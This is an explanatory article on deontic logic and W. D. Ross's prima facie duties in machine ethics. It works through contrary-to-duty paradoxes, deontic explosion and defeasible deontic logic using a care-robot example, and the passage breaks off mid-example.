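# Deontic Logic and Prima Facie Duties in Machine Ethics

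## What are deontic logic and prima facie duties, and why did machine ethics turn to them?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements about obligation, prohibition and permission. Prima facie duties, a notion from the philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), are moral duties that bind unless a stronger duty in the situation overrides them. Machine ethics tries to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. Since the early 2000s, its researchers have drawn on both ideas to build programs and robots that contain written moral rules.

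A care robot, for example, might work in a patient's home under a promise to report nothing that happens in the bedroom. One night the patient falls there and cannot get up, and the robot can fetch a nurse only by reporting the fall. It has an obligation to get the patient help, but the promise creates a prohibition on reporting. It also has permission to switch on the bedroom light, since no norm forbids that. The robot cannot satisfy both the obligation and the prohibition, so its designer has to decide in advance how it should reason when the two conflict.

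### Standard deontic logic

Obligation behaves rather like necessity, and permission rather like possibility. The comparison goes back at least to tenth-century Islamic thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Ernst Mally published a symbolic system in 1926, but the modern field began with a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who modeled his system on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. His operators applied to names of kinds of act, such as "attending", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* explains. Later logicians applied them to whole sentences, and the resulting system, standard deontic logic, became the benchmark for the field.

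It has one basic operator, O. If p is any sentence, Op means "it is obligatory that p". With ¬ for "not", two definitions supply the rest:

- Fp = O¬p. Something is forbidden when its negation is obligatory.
- Pp = ¬O¬p. Something is permitted when its negation is not obligatory.

A logician could also start from permission and define Op as ¬P¬p, or from prohibition and define Op as F¬p. With any of these starting points, permission is weak, meaning that it is the absence of a prohibition. Whatever is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional, like the robot's use of the light.

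Logicians interpret the operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Some of these worlds are ideal relative to the actual world, meaning that everything obligatory in the actual world holds in them. Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, Pp when p holds in at least one, and Fp when p holds in none. The actual world need not be ideal, because people and machines can violate their obligations, so Op does not imply p. Obligation differs from necessity in this respect, since whatever is necessary is true.

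Two principles of the system matter for everything that follows. The first is that obligation distributes over implication:

O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q. The second principle rules out conflicts:

Op → ¬O¬p

Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The possible-worlds account ensures this by requiring that there always be at least one ideal world. If p were both obligatory and forbidden, p and ¬p would both have to hold in that world, but no world contains a contradiction. The rest of the system is ordinary propositional logic plus a rule that makes every theorem obligatory, which logicians keep mostly for technical convenience.

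The care robot's norms lead to a contradiction in this logic. Let h stand for "the patient gets help" and r for "the robot reports the fall". The norms are Oh and O¬r. Help cannot come without a report, and if this is also true in the ideal worlds, then O(h → r). By the first principle, O(h → r) and Oh imply Or. By the second, Or implies ¬O¬r, which contradicts the promise of privacy, O¬r. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so a program that reasoned this way could conclude that it ought to do anything, including leave the patient on the floor. A designer who relies on standard deontic logic must therefore find and remove every possible conflict before writing the norms down.

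### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross regarded conflicts of duty as a normal part of moral life. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Two well-known theories offer ways to resolve this conflict. Kant held that duties such as promise-keeping never give way to the duty to relieve distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce the most good, so a promise has no moral weight of its own. Ross thought neither view matched what people believe on reflection, which is that promises normally come first but give way when the promise is trivial and the good at stake is very great.

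Ross's argument against Moore turns on a small calculation. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that some other act would produce 1,001 units for somebody to whom one has promised nothing. If the only duty is to produce the most good, the single extra unit obliges one to break the promise. Ross thought this plainly wrong, and held that only a much greater difference could justify the breach. The promise must then carry moral weight that does not come from its consequences. Ross listed seven sources of such weight, without claiming that the list was complete:

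- *Fidelity*: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that one makes by entering a conversation.
- *Reparation*: making up for one's own earlier wrongs.
- *Gratitude*: returning services that others have done.
- *Justice*: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not match what people merit.
- *Beneficence*: improving the condition of others.
- *Self-improvement*: improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
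- *Non-maleficence*: not injuring others.

Ross went on to argue that justice and self-improvement belong under beneficence, which leaves five basic duties (*William David Ross*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010).

Ross used "prima facie duty" to mean an objective feature that an act has because it is an act of a certain kind. He apologised for the Latin phrase, which means "at first appearance" and wrongly suggests that the duty may turn out to be an illusion. An act that breaks a promise tends to be wrong for that reason, and an act that relieves distress tends to be right for that reason. A single act can do both. The all-things-considered duty, which Ross called "duty proper", is what one ought to do once every such feature is taken into account, so it depends on the whole nature of the act. A prima facie duty still applies when other duties outweigh it. The robot that reports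 the fall still has a duty of fidelity to the patient, and so a reason to report no more than the nurse needs to know.

This distinction resolves the contradiction in the previous section. The robot can have both a prima facie duty to get help and a prima facie duty to keep silent, because neither settles what it ought to do overall. Only all-things-considered duties have to be free of conflict.

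A drawback of prima facie duties is that someone must judge which one prevails when they conflict. For Ross, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He thought some duties were weightier than others. The duty not to harm people is more stringent than the duty to do them good, and a promise usually outweighs a chance to be generous. But these are tendencies, and Ross wrote that for comparing the strength of duties in a particular case, "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down". The philosopher David McNaughton has argued that Ross cannot coherently hold both that some duties bind more than others and that no ranking exists. *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?* (2010) defends a reading of Ross that makes the two claims consistent.

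Ross also thought that we can be certain of the principles but not of how they apply. He considered it self-evident, like a mathematical axiom, that promises ought prima facie to be kept. But a judgement that a particular promise ought to be kept is, for him, never more than a probable opinion. He compared it to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody deduces from a list of the poem's merits and faults. A programmer can easily copy out the seven duties, but Ross offers no procedure for getting from them to a verdict.

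### Explicit ethical agents

Machine ethics took up these ideas because it aimed to build machines that could reason about ethics themselves. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts agents by how ethics enters their behaviour. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, as a watch does when it gets its owner to an appointment on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals, but nothing in it represents a moral consideration. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation, works out what it should do, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

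Moor recommended that research focus on explicit ethical agents, machines that act *from* ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them. This research would not first have to settle whether machines can be conscious. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. Because people disagree about ethics, Moor also proposed judging a robot by the quality of the justifications it can give rather than by how closely its choices match human ones. A machine that stores its principles in a form it can reason with has a clear advantage in giving such justifications.

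Researchers commonly divide the ways of putting principles into a machine into three groups: top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Artificial morality* (2005), by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, names all three in its full title. In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or a set of norms and program the machine to apply it. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its behaviour from examples, feedback or experience, and its designers may never state the standard in theoretical terms. A hybrid approach combines the two, for instance by having people supply the duties while an algorithm learns how to weigh them.

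Deontic logic belongs naturally to the top-down side. It is a formal language for stating norms, whatever their source. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) point out that ethical and legal norms differ in origin but not in the kind of consequences that follow from them, so the same logic can express a statute, a hospital's house rules or a moral code. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* records that roboticists began to propose deontic logic for encoding ethical rules in anticipation of military, medical and care-giving robots.

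Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, turned to Ross's prima facie duties after programming a simple utilitarian theory that adds up pleasure and displeasure. They gave up that theory as a complete account because it could justify killing one person to save five. They thought Ross's list kept the best of several theories, since the first four duties are Kantian in spirit, beneficence and non-maleficence come from utilitarianism, and self-improvement preserves what is sound in ethical egoism. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, add that designers can choose a different set of duties for medicine, business or journalism, and can add or delete a duty when experience shows the need.

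The Andersons also saw a gap in Ross's theory, which leaves conflicts between duties to intuition, something machines lack. They thought relying on intuition was unsatisfactory for people too, since people may have no intuition about a case, or may favour whichever duty excuses what they already wanted to do. Their hybrid remedy was a program that learned a principle for weighing duties from the verdicts of ethicists. Logicians have mostly used defeasible rules instead, whose conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger contrary rule applies.

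### What written norms were meant to provide

The main alternative to writing norms down is to let a machine learn them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing by the designer's standard. Over many trials it learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *learned model* is any system whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from written rules, such as a robot's trained policy or a language model trained on text.

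Learning has advantages, especially for skills whose rules nobody can state, such as walking across a cluttered room. But Kim, Hooker and Donaldson list three difficulties with learned values: reward functions that cannot adequately represent complex ethical norms, biased data, and opacity. The care robot illustrates the first. A designer might deduct points whenever the robot discloses something private. The robot would then have to decide whether to report a fall, a missed tablet or a visitor who stays the night by weighing that same deduction against the reward for the patient's health, and no single deduction is likely to produce the right decision in every case.

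Explicit norms were supposed to do better in three ways, one of which is transparency. If the robot reports the fall because a written rule places safety above privacy, an inspector can read the rule and follow the derivation from it to the act. A trained policy has no such derivation, and Neufeld and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for adding a logical component to a learning agent.

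Another reason is that norms change. A hospital may decide next month that robots should ask the patient before calling anyone. If designers have trained the old norm into a policy, they must retrain the policy from scratch, but if the norm is in a separate list, they can edit the list without changing the policy. They still need to check how the edit affects behaviour, because a new rule can conflict with an old one.

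The last is defined behaviour after a violation. Sometimes every available action breaks some norm, and a machine that recognises only compliance and non-compliance has no basis for choosing among them. Neufeld and colleagues want such a machine to pick the lesser evil and to obey any obligation that the violation creates. For example, a robot that has broken its promise of privacy might be obliged to tell the patient what it disclosed and to whom.

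The designer must still choose the norms and get the machine to recognise the facts to which they apply. A robot that cannot tell a fall from a nap cannot reliably apply a rule about falls, and Moor thought in 2007 that the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to the project. The logic also has its own difficulties. In the preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the proceedings of a 2023 conference, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) complained that machine ethics seemed to have overlooked problems long familiar to deontic logicians, including conflicting obligations. Standard deontic logic is especially ill-suited to providing the third benefit, because it defines obligation only in terms of ideal worlds, in which nobody has violated anything, and cannot rank the worlds that fall short.

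## How can a logic say what to do after a duty has been broken?

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that takes effect when someone violates another obligation. A person who has hurt a friend ought to apologise, and a borrower who returns a library book late ought to pay the fine. Legal and moral codes contain many such rules because people sometimes break the others.

Machine ethicists also hoped that written norms would define what an agent does after a violation. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) describes agents that must act in changing environments, with incomplete information, on norms that are unstable and often conflict. Such an agent will sometimes break a norm. The care robot might disclose something private because it misheard a question, or give a report that was routine yesterday but that the hospital has just forbidden. Punishing violations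 during training can make them rarer, but the robot still needs to know what to do after one.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that standard deontic logic cannot represent properly:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
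4. Jones does not go.

This situation is ordinary. The four sentences are consistent and independent, meaning that none follows from the others. A satisfactory translation into logic should preserve both properties.

Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most direct translation is:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

A contradiction follows in four steps:

5. Og → Ot (from 2, because obligation distributes over implication)
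6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (from 6, because nothing is both obligatory and forbidden)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The care robot's two duties led to a contradiction because it could not satisfy both, but Jones could have satisfied every norm on the list by telling his neighbours and then going. The contradiction in his case appears only because he stays at home.

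The translation treats the two conditional sentences differently. In line 2 the operator O covers the whole conditional, and in line 3 it covers only the second half. Treating them alike removes the contradiction but destroys independence:

- If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1. Jones goes in every ideal world, so in those worlds any conditional that begins "if Jones does not go" is true, whatever comes next. Sentence 1 therefore also implies O(¬g → t), and the logic gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home.
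- If sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false. By the same reasoning, if Jones goes, he ought to set fire to the house.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all logicians now agree that no combination of a one-place O and the ordinary "if ... then" can express a sentence like the third.

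A logician could instead drop the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, few people do this because Ot and O¬t would both still follow, and in any logic of this family one such pair makes everything obligatory. Standard deontic logic also faces a problem called the *pragmatic oddity*. Suppose that you ought to keep a promise, that you ought to apologise if you break it, and that you do break it. The logic combines the two resulting obligations into one, so you ought to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, avoid this by combining two obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other.

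Most repairs involve two patterns of inference. *Factual detachment* derives Oq from "p is true" and "if p, then q ought to be the case". *Deontic detachment* derives Oq from "p ought to be the case" and the same conditional. Since Jones does not go, factual detachment implies that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, but since he ought to go, deontic detachment implies that he ought to tell them. A logic that allows both patterns without restriction therefore produces a conflict. There may be no single remedy. Thomason argues that the paradox has resisted solution since 1963 because it combines several separate problems, including how to formalise conditional obligations and how the meaning of an unconditional "ought" varies with context.

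### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester published a shorter and harder case in 1984. Smith ought not to murder Jones. If Smith does murder Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones.

Suppose Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Suppose also that Smith does murder Jones. By factual detachment, Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Whoever murders gently murders, and in standard deontic logic anything that follows logically from an obligatory act is itself obligatory. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the assumption that he ought not to.

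This contradiction needs only one conditional, so reinterpreting Chisholm's second sentence does not remove it. The case also casts doubt on factual detachment. It is hard to accept that Smith acquires a real obligation to murder gently merely because Smith is going to murder, when Smith can still avoid the murder altogether.

The case also rules out two natural repairs. One assigns the violated duty and the secondary duty to different times, but Smith violates the first and fulfils the second at the same moment. The other treats the condition of an obligation as a state of affairs and its content as an act, but Prakken and Sergot point out that murdering and murdering gently are both acts. They add a case in which the condition and the content are both states of affairs: under the rules for a holiday cottage, there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white.

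### Ranking the worlds that fall short

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. In 1969 the logician Bengt Hansson proposed ranking them from better to worse and making conditional obligation the basic notion. This is *dyadic* deontic logic, so named because its operator takes two sentences:

O(p|q) is true when p holds in all the best worlds in which q holds.

A conditional obligation has the form "p is obligatory given q". An unconditional obligation Op is then an obligation given something trivially true, so it depends on the best of all the worlds.

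Chisholm's sentences become Og, O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. All of them are true if the possible outcomes rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. Jones tells his neighbours and goes.
2. Jones goes unannounced.
3. Jones stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. Jones tells them he is coming and stays at home.

Jones goes in the best world. He tells them in the best of the worlds where he goes, but not in the best of the worlds where he stays at home. The sentences are also independent. For example, swapping the last two outcomes in the ranking makes the third sentence false and leaves the others true. The same approach handles Forrester's case, because the best worlds contain no murder, and in the best of the worlds with a murder, the murder is gentle.

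The drawback of Hansson's logic is that factual detachment fails. The logic contains the right conditional obligation, that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming if he stays at home. But his staying at home does not change the ranking, so O¬t does not follow. Ot does follow, because Jones tells his neighbours in the best world of all. A machine in Jones's position that acted on its unconditional obligations would therefore announce a visit that it was not going to make.

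Many logicians have therefore added a restricted form of factual detachment. One may infer Op from O(p|q) only if q is *settled*, meaning that nobody can now prevent it. This fits Jones's case, since he should stop planning to announce his visit only when it is too late to go. But by Hansson's definition O(q|q) is always true, because q holds in all the best q-worlds. The rule would then make an unavoidable murder obligatory, while the original prohibition on murder still stood.

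### Obligations that change over time

One way to avoid that result is to let obligations change as events become settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such system, which Daniel Rönnedal published in 2018. In it, every obligation holds at a particular time.

Suppose that Jones's last train leaves at noon and that he would phone his neighbours at one. At eleven he can still go, so he ought to go and ought to phone at one, even if he intends to stay at home. By half past twelve he has missed the train, so it is settled that he will not go. The third sentence now applies, and he ought not to phone at one. The two obligations concern the same phone call, but they hold at different times and so do not conflict. This approach gives both of the conclusions people expect and avoids the pragmatic oddity.

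It fails when all the norms apply at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example adapted from Prakken and Sergot, again about a cottage:

- There ought to be no dog.
- If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign.
- If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign.
- There is a dog.

Since there ought to be no dog, there ought to be no sign. Since there is a dog now, and the present is settled, there ought to be a sign. These obligations contradict each other, and attaching times to the sentences does not help, because both hold at the same moment. Nor has the first duty lapsed, since the owner can still take the dog away. A machine will encounter many norms of this form, such as a rule that a door must stay shut and that an alarm must sound while it is open.

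### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic that handles the cottage example without relying on time. In the version they published in 2002, something can be fixed in two senses, either given what the people involved have decided to do or whatever they decide. *Actual* obligations are based on the first sense and *ideal* obligations on the second.

In both cases the logic permits a restricted factual detachment. From O(p|q), one can infer that p is obligatory if q is fixed in the relevant sense and both p and ¬p are still possible. The last condition prevents an unavoidable murder from becoming obligatory, since not committing it is impossible.

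Suppose Jones has firmly decided to stay at home, though he could still go. His ideal obligation is to go and to tell his neighbours, but his actual obligation is not to tell them. These are different kinds of obligation, so they do not contradict each other, and the logic can also express that Jones has violated a duty. Similarly, a dog owner who has decided to keep the dog has an actual obligation to put up a sign and an ideal obligation to have neither dog nor sign. Carmo and Jones listed nine requirements for a solution, including consistency, independence, freedom from the pragmatic oddity and the ability to handle timeless cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their logic meets all nine.

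It also raises the serious objection that the two kinds of obligation require incompatible behaviour, so they cannot both guide action. If the ideal ones guide action, it is unclear what the actual ones are for. If the actual ones do, Jones can escape his duty to help simply by deciding not to. But a person who can still keep a promise ought to keep it, whatever he or she has decided. A robot built on this logic would need to work out its duties before committing to a plan, or the plan could cancel the duties it breaks.

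More recent work has found mathematical faults in the logic. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, examines the conditions that Carmo and Jones have proposed since 1997 for what is obligatory in a given context, where a context is a set of possible worlds. Three of them are enough to produce a strange result:

- Condition (b): whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on which worlds in that context make it true.
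- Condition (e): an obligation in one context remains in force in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it.
- Condition (f): an obligation that holds in two contexts also holds in the context that combines them.

A student called James may get an A, B, C or D in an exam. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C. Condition (b) implies that the grade ought to be "A or C" in both contexts, because C is impossible in the first and A is impossible in the second. Condition (f) then implies that the grade ought to be A or C when all four grades are possible. If an A is out of reach, the grade still ought to be A or C by (e), which means C by (b). James therefore ought to get a C even though he could get a B.

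This affects the latest version of the logic, published in 2022. Kjos-Hanssen also proves that under another combination of conditions from the series, every outcome that is still possible becomes obligatory once a duty is violated. If Jones decided to stay at home, he would be obliged both to tell his neighbours he is coming and not to tell them.

Kjos-Hanssen classified every model of the strongest system, from 1997, that has finitely many worlds. In some models, nothing is obligatory. In others, the only obligatory propositions are those that already hold throughout the context. In the rest, exactly one world is forbidden, and the only real duty is to avoid it. None of these models can represent Chisholm's case, which needs at least two worlds where Jones fails in his duty, one where he stays at home silently and one where he stays at home after announcing a visit. Kjos-Hanssen verified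 the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

These conditions had caused problems before. According to a University of Hawaii page, Kjos-Hanssen, as a student, refuted a conjecture that Carmo and Jones could simply add condition (e), and Carmo and Jones later argued for keeping (e) and weakening other conditions. The results count against this set of conditions but not against ranking worlds in general, since Hansson's definition does not satisfy (e). When an A is possible, the best worlds are A-worlds, so the grade ought to be "A or C". When an A is not possible, the best worlds are B-worlds, and that obligation disappears.

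### Defining obligation by violation

A different approach adds a proposition meaning that a violation has occurred. The logician Alan Ross Anderson, who is unrelated to the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson, published it in 1956. Stig Kanger arrived at an equivalent definition independently at around the same time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* record. Let s mean "some norm has been violated", and let □ mean "necessarily". Then:

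Op = □(¬p → s)

Something is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings a violation, written s. Anderson also assumed that violations are avoidable (¬□s). This *Andersonian reduction* turns deontic logic into the logic of necessity with one extra symbol. That is convenient for programmers, because a program can treat s as a flag and check whether it is ever set.

The reduction does not solve Chisholm's paradox, since every theorem of standard deontic logic still holds, but it makes the problem clear. By the first two sentences, if Jones does not tell his neighbours, there must be a violation, because either he has not gone or he has gone without telling them. By the last two, if he does tell them, there must be one too. So s is true whether or not he tells them, which contradicts the assumption that violations are avoidable. A single flag also cannot show which norm Jones broke, or whether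 one of his options is worse than the other.

Philosophers have questioned whether the reduction explains obligation at all. If s means that someone has failed in an obligation, the definition is circular. Anderson first read s as liability to a sanction, which avoids the circularity but does not fit every duty. Failing to be kind to strangers, for example, carries no sanction, as Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*.

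John-Jules Meyer applied a similar idea to actions in 1988. In Meyer's system, an action is forbidden if performing it always leads to a state in which a violation flag V is true, and obligatory if *not* performing it is forbidden. This gives the right results for the promise example. You ought to keep the promise and not apologise afterwards, but if you break it, you are in a state of violation and ought to apologise.

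The system has its own problems, however. It cannot express that you did not keep the promise, and Meyer's suggested addition for this purpose brings back the pragmatic oddity. Albert Anglberger showed in 2008 that adding a ban on conflicting obligations absurdly implies that no possible action is forbidden. Some norms also seem to involve no action or agent. If a car's doors are open, a warning light ought to come on, but it is odd to say that the car has a duty to turn it on.

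### Encoding the paradoxes as programs

Researchers have also tried to reproduce the expected conclusions in *answer set programming*, in which a user writes rules and constraints and a solver finds *answer sets*, consistent collections of statements that satisfy them. The language has one kind of negation for statements that are false and another for statements the program cannot prove. The second kind lets a rule apply by default unless the program proves an exception.

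Gupta and colleagues represent an obligation as a constraint that rejects any answer set in which it is unfulfilled. To allow for violations, they add a condition under which the solver ignores the constraint. Their program for Chisholm's case works as follows:

- Reject any answer set in which Jones does not go, unless the program independently establishes that he does not go.
- Reject any answer set in which he goes without telling his neighbours.
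- Reject any answer set in which he does not go, unless it contains the statement that he does not tell them.
- Jones does not go.

The only answer set is one in which Jones neither goes nor tells his neighbours. If the programmers remove the last line and leave both of Jones's choices open, there are two answer sets: he goes and tells them, or he does neither. The same method yields a warning sign if and only if there is a dog. In Forrester's case, it allows no murder or a gentle one, but not any other kind.

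These are sensible results, and an existing solver can compute them. But the program obtains them by dropping the violated duty, so nothing in the answer set indicates that Jones still ought to have gone. Gupta and colleagues use the same device for a rule of etiquette that forbids eating with one's fingers but requires it if the host serves asparagus. Eating asparagus by hand is an exception to the rule, while Jones violates his duty by staying at home, but the program treats the two cases alike. It also has no answer set if Jones stays at home and tells his neighbours he is coming, because it cannot ignore the constraint against doing both. The programmers would have to provide for a second violation separately.

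Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use another kind of constraint, the *weak constraint*, which a solver may break by incurring a penalty. Each has a weight and a level of importance, and the solver looks for the answer sets with the smallest penalty, giving priority to the highest levels. Their programs share a core that covers, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent performs it. A contrary-to-duty obligation then takes a standard form, a penalty that applies if the agent has not performed the first act and the second is not obligatory. For Chisholm's third sentence, this would penalise an answer set in which Jones stays at home without a duty to keep silent.

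They also encode Ross's paradox, named after the jurist Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, so someone who fails to mail the letter could satisfy an obligation by burning it. Their program yields the obligation to mail the letter but no obligation to burn it.

Their fuller test is a version of the white-fence rule with an exception. There must be no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues warn against treating the second rule as an exception to the first, because that would make white fences acceptable, when they are only less bad than fences of another colour. In their program, they distinguish the second rule from the real exception by writing the seaside exception into both of the first two rules. When the cottage is by the sea and has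 a fence, no answer set contains an obligation to make the fence white.

This program also loses information. The common core rejects any answer set in which an action is obligatory and the agent does not perform it, so if Jones stays at home, the duty to go cannot appear in the result. The solver registers its violation only as a penalty. Programmers must also set the weights and levels by hand, after working out which actions are incompatible and which obligations matter more. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that complicated sets of norms can lead to large programs. Duties to maintain a condition are especially awkward to encode. To keep a child dry, for example, the agent must avoid splashing the child and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming, so the programmers would have to encode the ways in which the child could get wet.

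## How can a logic handle exceptions and conflicting duties?

Jones broke his duty by staying at home, but a duty can also be overridden without anyone doing wrong, as in Ross's case of the broken appointment. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) use a similar case, in which you have promised to meet Emma for lunch and on the way find your friend Max drowning in a canal. They ask how two reasons for incompatible acts come to support only one of the acts.

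### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic rules conflicts out. Dropping that ban does not help, because two of its other principles then make everything obligatory. *Aggregation* combines obligations: if you ought to do p and you ought to do q, you ought to do both. *Inheritance*, which caused the trouble in Forrester's case, extends an obligation to whatever follows from it. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, set out how the two produce *deontic explosion*:

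1. Op and O¬p (the conflict)
2. O(p and ¬p) (by aggregation)
3. Oq, for any q whatever (by inheritance, because a contradiction implies everything)

One repair is to combine obligations only when they are consistent with each other. Van der Torre and Tan (2003) attribute this restriction to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Nair and Horty show that it is not enough. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. By inheritance, you ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. This is consistent with not meeting him, so the restricted rule still produces an obligation both not to meet Sam and either to meet him or throw him into a canal. You can fulfill that obligation only by throwing him into the canal, so by inheritance you ought to throw him in.

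Giving up aggregation altogether would resolve Sam's case, but it would also block sensible inferences. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, the law requires citizens to join the military or perform alternative service, and Smith's religion forbids her to join the military. Smith therefore ought to perform alternative service, but we can derive this only by combining the two principles.

The logician Lou Goble restricted inheritance instead. In Goble's logics, an obligation to do p extends to the consequences of p only if p is also permitted, meaning that no obligation opposes it. The duty to meet Sam fails this test, so the explosion does not occur. But the user has to add the permissions by hand. Without them, an obligation to sing and dance does not imply an obligation to sing. Strasser and colleagues make this step unnecessary with an *adaptive* logic, which treats obligations as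 free of conflict unless the premises show otherwise. If the premises contain no conflict, it gives the same conclusions as standard deontic logic.

These logics stop a conflict from spreading, but they do not resolve it. On the bank of the canal, you would still have obligations both to rescue Max and to meet Emma. A machine can do only one of these, so its designer needs a logic in which one duty can defeat another.

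### Defeasible deontic logic

Machine ethicists have often used *defeasible deontic logic* for this purpose. It grew out of defeasible logic, a system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, lists its five ingredients and illustrates them with birds:

- *Facts* are indisputable statements, such as "Tweety is an emu".
- *Strict rules*, written with →, have no exceptions. Emus are birds.
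- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, hold unless there is contrary evidence. Birds typically fly.
- *Defeaters*, written with ⇝, block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one. If an animal is heavy, it might not be able to fly. Its weight is a reason not to conclude that it flies, but does not show that it cannot.
- The *superiority relation*, written with >, states which of two conflicting rules prevails. If the rule that birds with broken wings do not fly is superior to the rule that birds fly, a bird with a broken wing does not fly.

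The superiority relation must not contain cycles, and it applies only between rules whose conclusions directly contradict each other. A strict rule's conclusion is beyond dispute only if its conditions are. When a strict rule depends on a condition established only defeasibly, a contrary rule can defeat it like any other rule.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, add obligations and permissions. In their system a rule's conclusion is an obligation or a permission, and its conditions can include obligations that the logic has already derived. A rule is *applicable* when all its conditions hold. Unless the facts already settle the matter, p is obligatory if it passes two tests:

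1. At least one applicable rule makes p obligatory.
2. Every rule for ¬p, including defeaters and permissions, is either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for p.

In the second test, any kind of rule can beat a contrary obligation, but only an obligation rule can beat a defeater or a permission. Neufeld and colleagues compare the procedure to a debate in which one side argues for the conclusion, opponents raise every counterargument, and the first side then rebuts them all.

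If two applicable rules conflict and neither is superior, both fail the second test, and the logic derives neither obligation. It can derive both Op and O¬p only if the facts themselves conflict. Otherwise, deriving both would require every rule on each side to have a stronger rule on the other side, and with finitely many rules the superiority relation would then contain a cycle.

The logic avoids explosion partly because its language is limited. Its rules use only simple statements and their negations, so it cannot derive a duty to "meet Sam or throw him into a canal". The same limit makes it hard to express Smith's legal duty to join the military or perform alternative service.

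In return, the logic is fast. Maher proved that the time needed to compute every conclusion grows in proportion to the size of the rule set, and Governatori and colleagues proved the same for their version with obligations and permissions. Once their algorithm has settled a statement, it deletes that statement from the conditions of the remaining rules and discards any rule that can no longer apply. The running time stays proportional because the algorithm deletes each occurrence only once. This speed matters for a robot that has to check its norms before every action.

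### A promise, an accident and a lifeguard

The example of Emma and Max needs only two rules. Let "stop" mean that you stop at the canal to help. Each arrow leads to an obligation:

- r1: promised ⇒ ¬stop (if you have promised to meet someone, you ought not to stop on the way)
- r2: drowning ⇒ stop (if someone is drowning, you ought to stop)
- r2 > r1

On an ordinary day, the only fact is that you made a promise. Rule r1 is applicable and r2 is not, so you ought to keep going. When Max falls in, r2 becomes applicable too. It supports stopping, and the only contrary rule, r1, is weaker, so you ought to stop. The obligation to keep going no longer follows, because no rule supporting it is stronger than r2. If the designer had forgotten to state the priority, neither obligation would follow.

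Now suppose that a lifeguard is already pulling Max out, which excuses passers-by from helping. This is an exception to the exception, and a defeater can express it:

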